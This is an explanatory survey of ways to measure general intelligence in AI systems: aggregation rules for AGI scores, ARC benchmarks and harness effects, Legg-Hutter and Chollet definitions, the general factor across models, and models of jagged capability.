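There were too few good tests to put the framework into practice. When Burnell and colleagues announced it, they also opened a contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, to fill the largest gaps, which were in learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The prizes totalled $200,000, half for the best two entries in each of the five tracks and half for the four best entries overall. Entrants had a month, until 16 April, and the results were due on 1 June.

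*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, a winner's account, describes two new benchmarks entered in the contest, one for metacognition and one for executive functions. The second, which uses games, won a track prize. According to another entrant's account, *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), the organisers wanted to solve the problem that existing benchmarks mix up recall and reasoning. A high score on them may only mean that a model has seen something similar in training. Games can help because the designer can invent rules that no model has seen before. But designing a game is only the first stage of DeepMind's protocol. Placing a model in the profile also requires giving the game to a representative sample of adults.

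DeepMind's next contest concerned reliability. On 24 November, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, 2026) announced a benchmark of 544 prompts. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the benchmark tests whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time. A three-week contest offered $50,000 for tasks that the leading models still get wrong. A profile may not show this kind of failure, because a model can outperform most people on average and still be unreliable.

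### Choosing an aggregation rule

Suppose a system scores 95% in nine domains and 5% in the tenth. There are at least three reasonable ways to combine the results.

- The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by ten: (9 × 95 + 5) ÷ 10 = 86%. The AGI Score works this way.
- The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root: (95⁹ × 5)^(1/10) ≈ 70.8%.
- The minimum is the lowest score, 5%.

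The rules also disagree about which improvements matter and which of two systems is better, as small changes to the example show.

| Scores in the ten domains | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% in nine, 5% in one | 86% | 70.8% | 5% |
| The same, but the weak domain rises to 10% | 86.5% | 75.9% | 10% |
| The same, but one strong domain rises to 100% | 86.5% | 71.1% | 5% |
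| 70% in all ten | 70% | 70% | 70% |

With the arithmetic mean, five extra points raise the score by the same amount in any domain, so a developer might as well improve whatever is easiest. With the geometric mean, they raise it far more in the weak domain. The uneven system scores well above the uniform one under the first rule, almost the same under the second and far below it under the third.

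The right choice depends on what the score is for. The arithmetic mean is the share of jobs the system will get right if each job draws on one domain, every domain supplies the same number of jobs, and the scores are success rates. The mean is also a sensible way to track overall progress from year to year.

The geometric mean suits work that needs every ability at once. Suppose a project has ten steps, one from each domain, and fails if any step fails. The uneven system finishes about 3.2% of such projects (0.95⁹ × 0.05) and the uniform system about 2.8% (0.7¹⁰). The geometric mean is the tenth root of this success rate, so the two always rank systems in the same order.

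The minimum is the best rule for checking a claim that a system matches people in every ability, or for deciding whether to let it work unsupervised where its weakest ability could cause harm. It is a poor measure of progress because it doesn't change when only the other abilities improve.

None of these rules measures danger well, because a single strong ability can make a system dangerous. *A Definition of AGI* therefore gives separate definitions of AI that could create a pandemic or carry out cyberwarfare, and notes that such systems could arrive before AGI.

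All three rules give 100% to a system with full marks in every domain, so the choice of rule doesn't affect whether a system meets the full standard. It does change the scores of systems below that standard, including every quasi-AGI.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, and warn that a system that scored 90% but had no long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the ten results along with the total. This is good advice, but the engine comparison is an argument against their own scoring rule, which lets excellent mathematics make up for having no memory.

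### Fourati's stricter score

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes to fix this by changing the rule. He uses a family of averages, called generalised means, with an adjustable number p. For scores s₁ to sₙ, the formula is

((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

The formula gives the arithmetic mean when p is 1. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean at −1, and approaches the minimum as p falls without limit. For the example with nine scores of 95% and one of 5%, the harmonic mean is about 34%.

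Fourati calculates the result for all values of p from −1 to 1 and takes the average, which is the area under the curve divided by the width of that range. The uneven system in the example would get about 66%. He then applies this method to the published domain scores. He uses an overall score of 58% for GPT-5, while the current version of *A Definition of AGI* has 57%.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
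| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's average over p | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5's geometric mean of 16% depends heavily on the number used in place of zero. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, which would make the whole mean zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth of full marks. With the current domain scores, that floor gives about 15%, but a floor of 1% gives about 39%. No test can distinguish a memory one millionth as good as a person's from no memory at all, so we can learn almost nothing about GPT-5 from the 16%.

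Fourati's average depends less on the floor, but it still penalizes zeros heavily. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth would get less than 40%. The score would also change abruptly once the zero was gone. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for memory storage and is otherwise the same. With the current domain scores, its arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 60%, but its geometric mean would jump from 15% to 54%. A jump that large is appropriate if memory really does limit everything else; otherwise, the arithmetic mean is closer to the truth. The formula can't be used to decide between them, because the answer depends on how much a system's other work improves when it gains a memory.

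A strict rule also makes the division into domains more important. GPT-5 gets 70% for on-the-spot reasoning, but Fourati finds that taking a weighted geometric mean of the abilities within that domain lowers this to 19%, because GPT-5 scores zero for adaptation. He concludes that even 24% is probably too generous. But any broad ability will contain a zero if testers divide it finely enough, even for most people. For example, someone who can't read music would score zero on part of hearing if it were divided finely enough.

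As further support, Fourati notes that 24% is close to the 18% GPT-5 Pro scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and that GPT-4's 7% is close to the 6% it scored on a hard reasoning benchmark. This is weak evidence, because a benchmark's writers can raise or lower everyone's scores by choosing easier or harder questions, so two percentages on different scales can easily match by chance.

Fourati also applied his method to 17 ordinary benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored highest of the four models tested, at 67%. When benchmarks leave out abilities like long-term memory, even a strict scoring rule can't penalise weaknesses in those abilities, and Fourati warns against reading the resulting score as progress towards AGI.

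### Disputed choices

Equal weights are easy to criticise, since moving a mouse pointer quickly hardly seems to matter as much as planning. Each is worth one point in the AGI Score, while correct English usage is worth three. Hendrycks and colleagues say nobody knows how important each broad ability is in an AI system, so they gave all ten the same weight to emphasise breadth. They accept that other weightings could be reasonable. In practice, the domain weights affect the score less than the aggregation rule does. Doubling the weight of any one domain would put GPT-5 between 52% and 61%, a much smaller change than switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean.

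A deeper problem is that CHC theory groups abilities that rise and fall together in people, and machines may not follow the same pattern. In people, good on-the-spot reasoning strongly predicts success on other tests. Hendrycks and colleagues say that this need not hold for AI, and they treat the Raven puzzles only as a test of finding patterns. Burnell and colleagues go further. They think some parts of human cognition will probably turn out to be irrelevant to AI, and that machines have abilities people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers. Their list already includes a non-human ability, taking in text directly without seeing or hearing it. Both groups acknowledge the problem, but neither shows that the ten categories are the right ones for machines, which would take statistical evidence about which machine abilities go together.

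The two groups disagree most clearly about tools. Many AI products make up for missing long-term memory by giving the model a great deal of text at once or by searching stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They test memory in a new session with external tools switched off, because they believe that long inputs take a lot of computation and will fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because they care about what it can do, not how. They admit that tools can spoil a test, since a history quiz no longer measures a system's memory if the system can search the internet.

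A person with amnesia who keeps a careful diary may never miss an appointment but still cannot recognise a new colleague. An employer mainly wants to know whether the person keeps appointments, while a doctor wants to know about the amnesia. Testers could measure both a system's memory and how well its notes compensate by running the 48-hour story test with and without the notes. If the notes made up for the missing memory, the zero for memory storage would still be true of the model but would matter little to its users. If the notes worked for two days but failed after a month, Hendrycks and colleagues would be right about the limits of workarounds.

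Contaminated tests threaten both approaches. Many of the benchmarks behind the AGI Score are public, and a model may have been trained on the answers. Hendrycks and colleagues advise testers to rephrase questions or write similar ones, and they make many of the pass marks conditional on checks for memorisation. Because they define tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, testers can replace a leaked test without changing the definition. They accept that two careful testers can therefore give the same model different scores. DeepMind's private, audited tests would make results more consistent, but outsiders could not see the questions and would have to trust the auditor.

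## Is generality one thing that can be measured?

The AGI Score and DeepMind's cognitive profile both begin with a list of human abilities, so anyone who rejects the list can reject the result. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed this as a formula. Their definition avoids the problem because it doesn't mention people or particular skills.

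### The Legg-Hutter measure

The formula gives an agent a score, written Υ (the Greek letter upsilon):

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that chooses each action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. A maze and a game of chess are both environments.
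- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.

Simple environments count for more because each extra bit in an environment's program halves its weight. An environment whose program is ten bits longer than another's counts about a thousandth as much (2⁻¹⁰ = 1/1,024). The weights add up to no more than 1, so the sum stays finite even though there are infinitely many environments.

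The result is a continuum with no special threshold at the human level. An agent can raise its score by doing better in an environment it already handles or by coping with a new one, so the formula combines performance and generality in one number. Genewein and colleagues use the name "Universal AI" for the highest possible score, the scale's theoretical endpoint.

Nobody can calculate the score, because it covers infinitely many environments and no program can work out K in every case. Proving that a program is the shortest one requires ruling out all the shorter ones, and some of those run for so long that nobody can tell whether they will ever finish. Testers can only approximate the measure with a sample of environments. AGI Society lists one such attempt, José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe's Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, which generates interactive environments automatically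 and can test agents of very different speeds and abilities.

The score also depends on the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language used to measure program length. Suppose a guessing game takes 2 bits in one language and a maze takes 5. Agent A earns 0.9 in the game and 0.1 in the maze, while agent B earns the reverse. These two environments add 0.228 to A's score (0.9 ÷ 4 + 0.1 ÷ 32) and 0.053 to B's. In a language where the maze takes 2 bits and the game takes 5, these contributions swap.

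This effect is limited because a program can translate one general-purpose language into another, so K never changes by more than the length of the translator. But a 100-bit translator could still change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Someone who wanted a particular agent to beat a rival could design a language with a very short program for an environment that suits that agent, and much longer programs for everything else. The choice of language can therefore have a similar effect to a list of human abilities, even though the formula doesn't contain one.

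### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist François Chollet argued that skill is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can make a system skilled by training it on enough data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. The definition accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how different the new tasks were from familiar ones. If two people start with the same knowledge and reach the same chess rating, one after a thousand games and the other after a million, they are equally skilled, but the faster learner is more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

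Chollet built a test on this idea and later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. The foundation defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the test has changed. In ARC-AGI-1, released in 2019, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. The tasks require only basic ideas such as objects and symmetry. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of them by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024, systems that continued training during the test reached 53.5%, and models that reason step by step later did better. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with tasks that take people about 300 seconds, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1.

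Practice can undermine both tests. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check its own answers and train on the correct ones, until little in the real test is new to it. *ARC-AGI-3* says the foundation believes this has happened, intentionally or not. During one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to the colours used in ARC puzzles, although the instructions mentioned neither the colours nor the test's name. In November 2026, ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. We can't tell from those scores alone how much came from efficient learning and how much from practice.

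ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has at most seven kinds of action, and gets no instructions or stated goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model is not penalised for thinking longer.

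The foundation reports that people can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person wouldn't necessarily score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

### One model, two scores

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the tests, reports that the best system in 2025 on an early preview of ARC-AGI-3 was a specialist, a small image-processing network that learned by trial and error and scored 12.58%. When the full test came out in March 2026, the leading general-purpose models all scored below 1%, according to *ARC-AGI-3*.

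By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. OpenAI investigated and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses a standard set-up, without special settings for each company, to keep comparisons fair.

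When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, the foundation tested it both ways and published the results on the same day. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning and summarises long records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for different amounts of reasoning:

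| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Every row compares the same model under different settings. Astra did better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning, so memory between moves mattered more than the amount of reasoning before each move. The best run with the adapter also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000.

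TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, still a large improvement. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because a model without it has to rebuild its plan from notes after every move, which the human testers did not have to do.

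Even so, 99.9% is the score of a model together with its software harness. TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. If a good harness can do that for a weaker model, a buyer can't tell from a perfect score how a model will perform without its harness. A useful report of generality therefore has to specify the harness as well as the human baseline.

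Astra's results also contradicted the foundation's prediction that AI systems would need far more exploration than people even when they eventually solved a game. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The baseline is the median among people who finished the level, so it leaves out those who gave up.

These results measure only part of what Chollet defined. The count of actions starts with a game's first move, so it excludes the experience a model gained in training. Two models that make the same moves get the same score, even if one has practised on a million invented games and the other on none. The foundation keeps its test games private and makes them unlike existing ones, which reduces the advantage of practice but doesn't measure it. ARC Prize also notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike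 much of the real world. It declined to call Astra AGI, although OpenAI's president said he personally thought it was.

### The general factor

Psychologists measure generality in another way, by checking whether those who do well on one test of ability also tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman found in 1904 that this is true of people. Principal component analysis summarises the pattern by finding the single weighted combination of test scores that accounts for as much of the variation between people as possible. In human testing, this combination usually accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation, and psychologists use it as a measure of the general factor, g.

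Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied the same method to machines, treating 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025 as the people and 14 benchmarks as the mental tests. Developers had not run every model on every benchmark, so 58% of the scores were missing. Eight benchmarks had enough results to compare, and every pair of them was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. On five core benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, a single component accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models.

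A simpler explanation for that result than general intelligence is that newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, because developers have more computing power and data and try to improve every well-known benchmark. Shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged four to twelve for a similar reason, since older children have bigger feet and know more words. The result therefore may not be much stronger evidence of general intelligence than psychologists have for people, though it looks that way. Krakauer acknowledges this problem. To address it, he split the models into four periods and repeated the analysis on four benchmarks, which is like comparing children of the same age.

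| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of variation in one component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

His title refers to this rise and fall. He suggests that a second factor, separating skill at long chains of reasoning from broad recall, appeared with reasoning models. This is plausible because training a model to reason might improve its mathematics far more than its general knowledge.

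The evidence for a fall is weak, though. The last period contains only four models, and with so few, even unrelated scores would put at least a third of the variation in one component, and usually much more. Krakauer says there is too little data to confirm the second factor. The newest models were also close to the maximum score on several of the benchmarks. When most models score above 90% on a test, the remaining differences are small and partly random, so the test's correlations with other tests fall even if the underlying abilities still rise together.

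Comparing the general factor in models with the one in people also needs care, because a short list of benchmarks makes the factor look stronger. If every pair of K tests has the same correlation r, the main component accounts for (1 + (K − 1)r) ÷ K of the variation. With a correlation of 0.4, that is 55% for four tests and 45% for twelve. A larger study by Ilić and Gignac, which Krakauer cites, covered 591 models and 12 benchmarks and found a general factor accounting for about 66% of the variation. They concluded that the benchmarks measure achievement rather than intelligence.

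Even a strong general factor would not show that any one model is general. The factor describes differences between models, so it cannot reveal a weakness they all share. If every model scored zero for long-term memory, memory would contribute nothing to the variation in scores, and one component could still account for 95% of that variation. The AGI Score would reflect the weakness, because each model would lose ten points for it.

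### What a single index can show

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It has to deal with the fact that old and new models rarely take the same tests, because tests become too easy and developers stop using them. The method, benchmark stitching, estimates an ability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark from all the available results at once. A model's expected score is

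1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is a number for each benchmark that controls how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Suppose a is 1 for two benchmarks. An old model scores 50% on the easy one. A newer model scores 88% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one. The newer model's ability and the hard benchmark's difficulty are therefore both 2 points above the old model's ability. If the latest model takes only the hard test and scores 88%, its ability is another 2 points higher. Testers can now compare the old and latest models, even though they never took the same test.

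An index that stitches many benchmarks together is useful for tracking the pace of progress over many years. Genewein and colleagues call stitching a sound framework for extrapolating capabilities. But whoever builds the index chooses its zero point and the size of its units, so a difference of ten points has no meaning outside that index, and no value on the scale marks human level. The index also covers only abilities that have benchmarks.

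Its main assumption is that one number describes a model well enough. If so, a model with a higher C should do better on every benchmark, apart from random error. The three ARC tests offer a small check because they come from the same designers and measure related abilities. ARC Prize listed these scores in October and November 2026:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
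| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |

Fable ranks first on all three tests, as a single measure of generality would predict. However, Inkling beats Haiku by 20 points on ARC-AGI-2 but scores slightly lower on ARC-AGI-3. The differences between the lowest ARC-AGI-3 scores are small enough to be chance, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* mixes results from both harnesses. Still, the results fit the way an index separates models that are far apart in ability. An index is much less reliable for models that are close in ability but have different strengths.

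### Generality relative to a set of tasks

*The Relativity of AGI* raises a more fundamental objection to all these measures. It defines a system's generality as its expected performance on tasks drawn from a stated distribution, with stated limits on computing power, time and tools. A distribution is a list of possible tasks and the probability of each. The paper argues that without a stated distribution, the claim that a system is general is undefined rather than false.

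A single score for generality depends on how much each kind of task counts. Suppose a system succeeds at 95% of writing tasks and 20% of planning tasks. In an office where 90% of the work is writing and the rest is planning, it succeeds 87.5% of the time. If the proportions are reversed, it succeeds only 27.5% of the time. Neither figure is the system's real generality. The Legg-Hutter measure also depends on a choice of weights, because the weight of each environment changes with the programming language used to describe it.

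The paper then proves that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can stop a system from being an AGI. This result depends on defining AGI by a threshold. Suppose AGI requires a success rate of 87%. If writing falls from 90% to 89% of the office's work, the system's success rate drops only from 87.5% to 86.75%, but it no longer counts as an AGI. In general, when scores run from 0 to 1, changing one task in a hundred cannot change the average by more than 0.01. The result is therefore a good reason to report a score instead of a yes or no.

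The paper also proves that no computer program can correctly determine for every system whether it is an AGI, and this includes a system examining itself. The proof uses similar reasoning to the proof that no program can detect every bug in every other program. Engineers still test software despite that limit, and a test of 1,000 randomly chosen tasks can estimate a success rate of 90% to within about two percentage points. That is enough for grading if the system will face the same mixture of tasks in use, but not for a guarantee against rare disasters.

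### Are people general?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that human intelligence, the usual example of general intelligence, is not general. The co-authors include Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of the idea that language models will lead to human-level AI. In their view, evolution made people good at what they needed for survival, and people feel general because they cannot perceive what they are unable to do. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, loses to programs that are not especially hard to write, and people cannot navigate by echoes as bats do.

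Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say that a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This answer is convincing for measurement, because tests take place under real limits and what a brain could learn without them doesn't affect anyone's score.

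"General" may still be the right word. A general practitioner treats a wide range of common illnesses and refers the rest to specialists, and the title still makes sense. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they are arguing about words. They respond that a field needs precise language for its final goal, and that aiming to imitate people could lead researchers to neglect useful abilities that people lack.

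They also argue that broad generality is impossible, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no method beats every other when all possible problems count equally. Legg and Hutter's measure weights environments unequally, so the theorem doesn't rule out high scores on it. A more practical version of the argument is that a system with limited resources will do better if it concentrates on fewer tasks. This suggests that specialised systems will survive alongside general ones, but it isn't a reason to stop measuring breadth.

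Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace the concept of AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence, which can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do and can also fill gaps in human ability. They say progress would be easy to assess because testers could measure how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. This is close to Chollet's idea and shares its main difficulty, which is that someone still has to choose the new tasks and decide which are important. Goldfeder and colleagues reject OpenAI's definition partly because testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks to assess it, but testers would also need one to assess "anything important".

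### AGI as a research goal

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a position paper (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), focuses more on what happens when researchers pursue generality than on whether it exists. Using the same word makes people think they agree on a goal, and vague goals lead to weak experiments because almost any result can count as progress. The paper lists eight meanings of generality in machine learning, including doing many different tasks, coping with data unlike the training data, accepting many kinds of input and surprising people. A system could improve in one of these ways while getting worse in another.

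Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also object to treating the choice of a measure, such as universal intelligence, as purely technical. The choice reflects values too, so they want more people to have a say in it. They recommend several specific goals instead of a single one.

They doubt that ARC does more good than harm, because publicity about each new record encourages developers to chase scores. Experience with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 partly supports this, since the foundation itself came to suspect that models had effectively practised for them. But the foundation published that suspicion, and its two scores for Astra showed how much the harness mattered, so a well-documented benchmark can correct some of the confusion its publicity causes.

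The case for dropping AGI as a single goal is strong, but it leaves room for graded measures. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that disputed concepts are not inherently a problem. People still use the concepts of privacy and fairness, for example, while disagreeing about what they mean. They also credit Morris and colleagues with making disagreements about AGI explicit. A score reported with its tasks, weights and harness is much less likely to create a false sense of agreement than the word "AGI" alone.

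### Relative but useful

Inflation shows how a measure can be relative but useful. Statisticians choose a basket of goods, weight each item by how much people spend on it and track the total price. A pensioner and a student buy different things, so the official rate is not exactly right for either, and no true rate exists independently of any basket. Governments can still use the official rate to adjust pensions, because the basket is public and resembles what many people buy.

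If one AI system is at least as good as another at every task, it will score at least as high however the tasks are weighted. If each system is better at some tasks, the ranking depends on how much those tasks count. This applies to comparing a quasi-AGI with a skilled adult, since the machine is better at some tasks and clearly worse at others. Testers can still measure each difference precisely, but to say which is more capable overall, they have to decide what the abilities will be used for.

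## What follows if a system matches people on most tasks but not all?

Researchers call an uneven mix of strengths and weaknesses jaggedness. The roboticist Hans Moravec described a version of it in 1988, observing that computers needed surprisingly little computation for high-level reasoning but a great deal for basic perception. People are uneven too, but in familiar ways. If an accountant can explain a difficult tax rule, her clients can assume she can also copy a figure from one page to another. That assumption may be wrong for an AI system. How useful a quasi-AGI is therefore depends on which tasks it fails and whether its users can predict those failures.

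### The consultant experiment

The image of a jagged frontier comes from an experiment that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran in 2023 with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. They randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and training in writing prompts.

Some of the consultants did 18 realistic tasks involved in inventing and launching a new shoe, which the researchers expected GPT-4 to handle well. Others had to advise a company on which of its brands to invest in, a problem the researchers chose because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities. The right answer depended on details in interview notes, although a spreadsheet seemed to contain everything necessary.

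Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the shoe tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better results than those without it, but consultants who had it for the brand problem were 19% less likely to reach a correct solution. The model's persuasive answer led some of them away from a solution they might have found alone.

When the experiment ran, generative AI had been public for less than a year, and almost no rigorous field evidence existed on how it affected professional work (Harvard Business School, 2026). The study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal only in March 2026, by which time the model it tested was several generations old. The researchers had also looked for a task that GPT-4 would get wrong, so the loss on the brand problem does not estimate how often AI misleads people.

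Later research suggests that combining people and AI is difficult more generally. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) discuss a meta-analysis of 106 experiments and conclude that people working with AI often do worse than the better of the two would alone. Most of those experiments predate today's language models, and many used much simpler systems, so the size of the effect may be different with current models.

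### Why a good average can mislead

The consultants could not tell from a task which side of the frontier it was on. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans expresses this problem mathematically. He places all possible tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI has the right answer at scattered points and estimates the answers between them from the nearest known point on each side.

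Gans compares this to a bridge. The known answers are pylons, and the planks between them sag most in the middle. He assumes that the right answer changes randomly along the line, so that answers to distant tasks tend to differ more. In a gap of length X, the expected squared error at distance d from one end is then

d(X − d) ÷ X

The error is zero at each pylon, X/4 in the middle of the gap and X/6 on average.

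Suppose a bridge's spans are alternately 2 metres and 8 metres long. An engineer would correctly report an average span of 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 20% of the walk on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under their feet is 6.8 metres (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8). Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. If the pylons stand at random points, the walker's average is twice the engineer's.

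A walker who cannot see the pylons and will accept an average of at most 6 metres should stay off this bridge, even though the 5-metre figure is below that limit. In Gans's general rule, relying on the AI for everything is worthwhile only when the user's tolerance for error, q, is at least 1/(3λ), where λ is the number of known points per unit of length. On a benchmark that gave every gap equal weight, the required tolerance would appear to be half as large.

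The table shows how different improvements affect the bridge. The first two rows are Gans's example, and the others apply his formulas to it.

| Bridge | Repeating spans | Average span | Span the walker experiences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 m, 8 m | 5 m | 6.8 m |
| Twice as many pylons in the same pattern | 1 m, 4 m | 2.5 m | 3.4 m |
| The same number of pylons, evenly spaced | 5 m, 5 m | 5 m | 5 m |
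| One extra pylon in the short span | 1 m, 1 m, 8 m | 3.3 m | 6.6 m |
| One extra pylon in the long span | 2 m, 4 m, 4 m | 3.3 m | 3.6 m |

Doubling the pylons makes the bridge much safer, but the walker still spends 80% of the time on the longer spans. Gans uses this to explain why benchmark scores can rise steadily while surprising failures continue. The last two rows show a problem with incentives. The two extra pylons improve the average span equally, but only one of them makes the bridge acceptable to the walker, so a developer who cares only about the average has no reason to prefer that one.

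If the walker could see the pylons, they could also cross the original bridge safely by using only the short spans. Similarly, a system that doesn't deserve blind trust can still be valuable to someone who knows when to trust it. Developers can help by having the system give accurate confidence estimates, cite sources or decline to answer. Many also offer a slower reasoning mode, which in the model limits the error in the widest gaps. A user who can't see the gaps has to use that mode on every task or on none.

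Without such help, users have to learn where the system is reliable by trying tasks and checking the answers. Each check also gives them some information about similar tasks. Learning is slow when tasks differ in many ways or reliability changes abruptly, because a check then reveals little about other tasks. Users may also avoid a kind of task after a few bad results and never discover that a newer model does it well.

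Gans proves results about an imaginary system without measuring a real one. The inspection paradox also requires the user's tasks to be spread evenly along the line, but real requests cluster around common subjects, where developers have the most data. If the walker spent 80% of the time on the short spans, the experienced average would be 3.2 metres, which is better than the engineer's figure. People with ordinary requests may therefore find a system more reliable than its benchmarks indicate, while people with unusual requests may find it less reliable.

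### Measuring jaggedness

Meredith Ringel Morris, who led the work on levels of AGI, and other Google DeepMind researchers propose a "jaggedness index" in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) to measure how uneven a model's abilities are across tasks. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, which measures how much people differ. They cap the results between −3 and 3 so that one extraordinary skill does not dominate the index. The index is the standard deviation of these capped results.

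In the worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 on a mathematics contest where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5, so it was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles it was 1.02 standard deviations below the human average, and its index was 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro was above the human average on both, by 2.29 and 0.47 standard deviations, and its index was lower, at 0.91.

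This illustrates the method but is weak evidence of a trend. Morris and colleagues accept this, calling the two tasks a simplified scenario. The contest has 15 questions, so even a perfect score would be only 2.5 standard deviations above the human average. Once a model nears that limit, its mathematics score can barely rise even if its ability keeps improving, so the model will look smoother as its weaker score catches up. The index also needs a separate measure of ability, because a system that was equally bad at everything would have a perfect score of zero.

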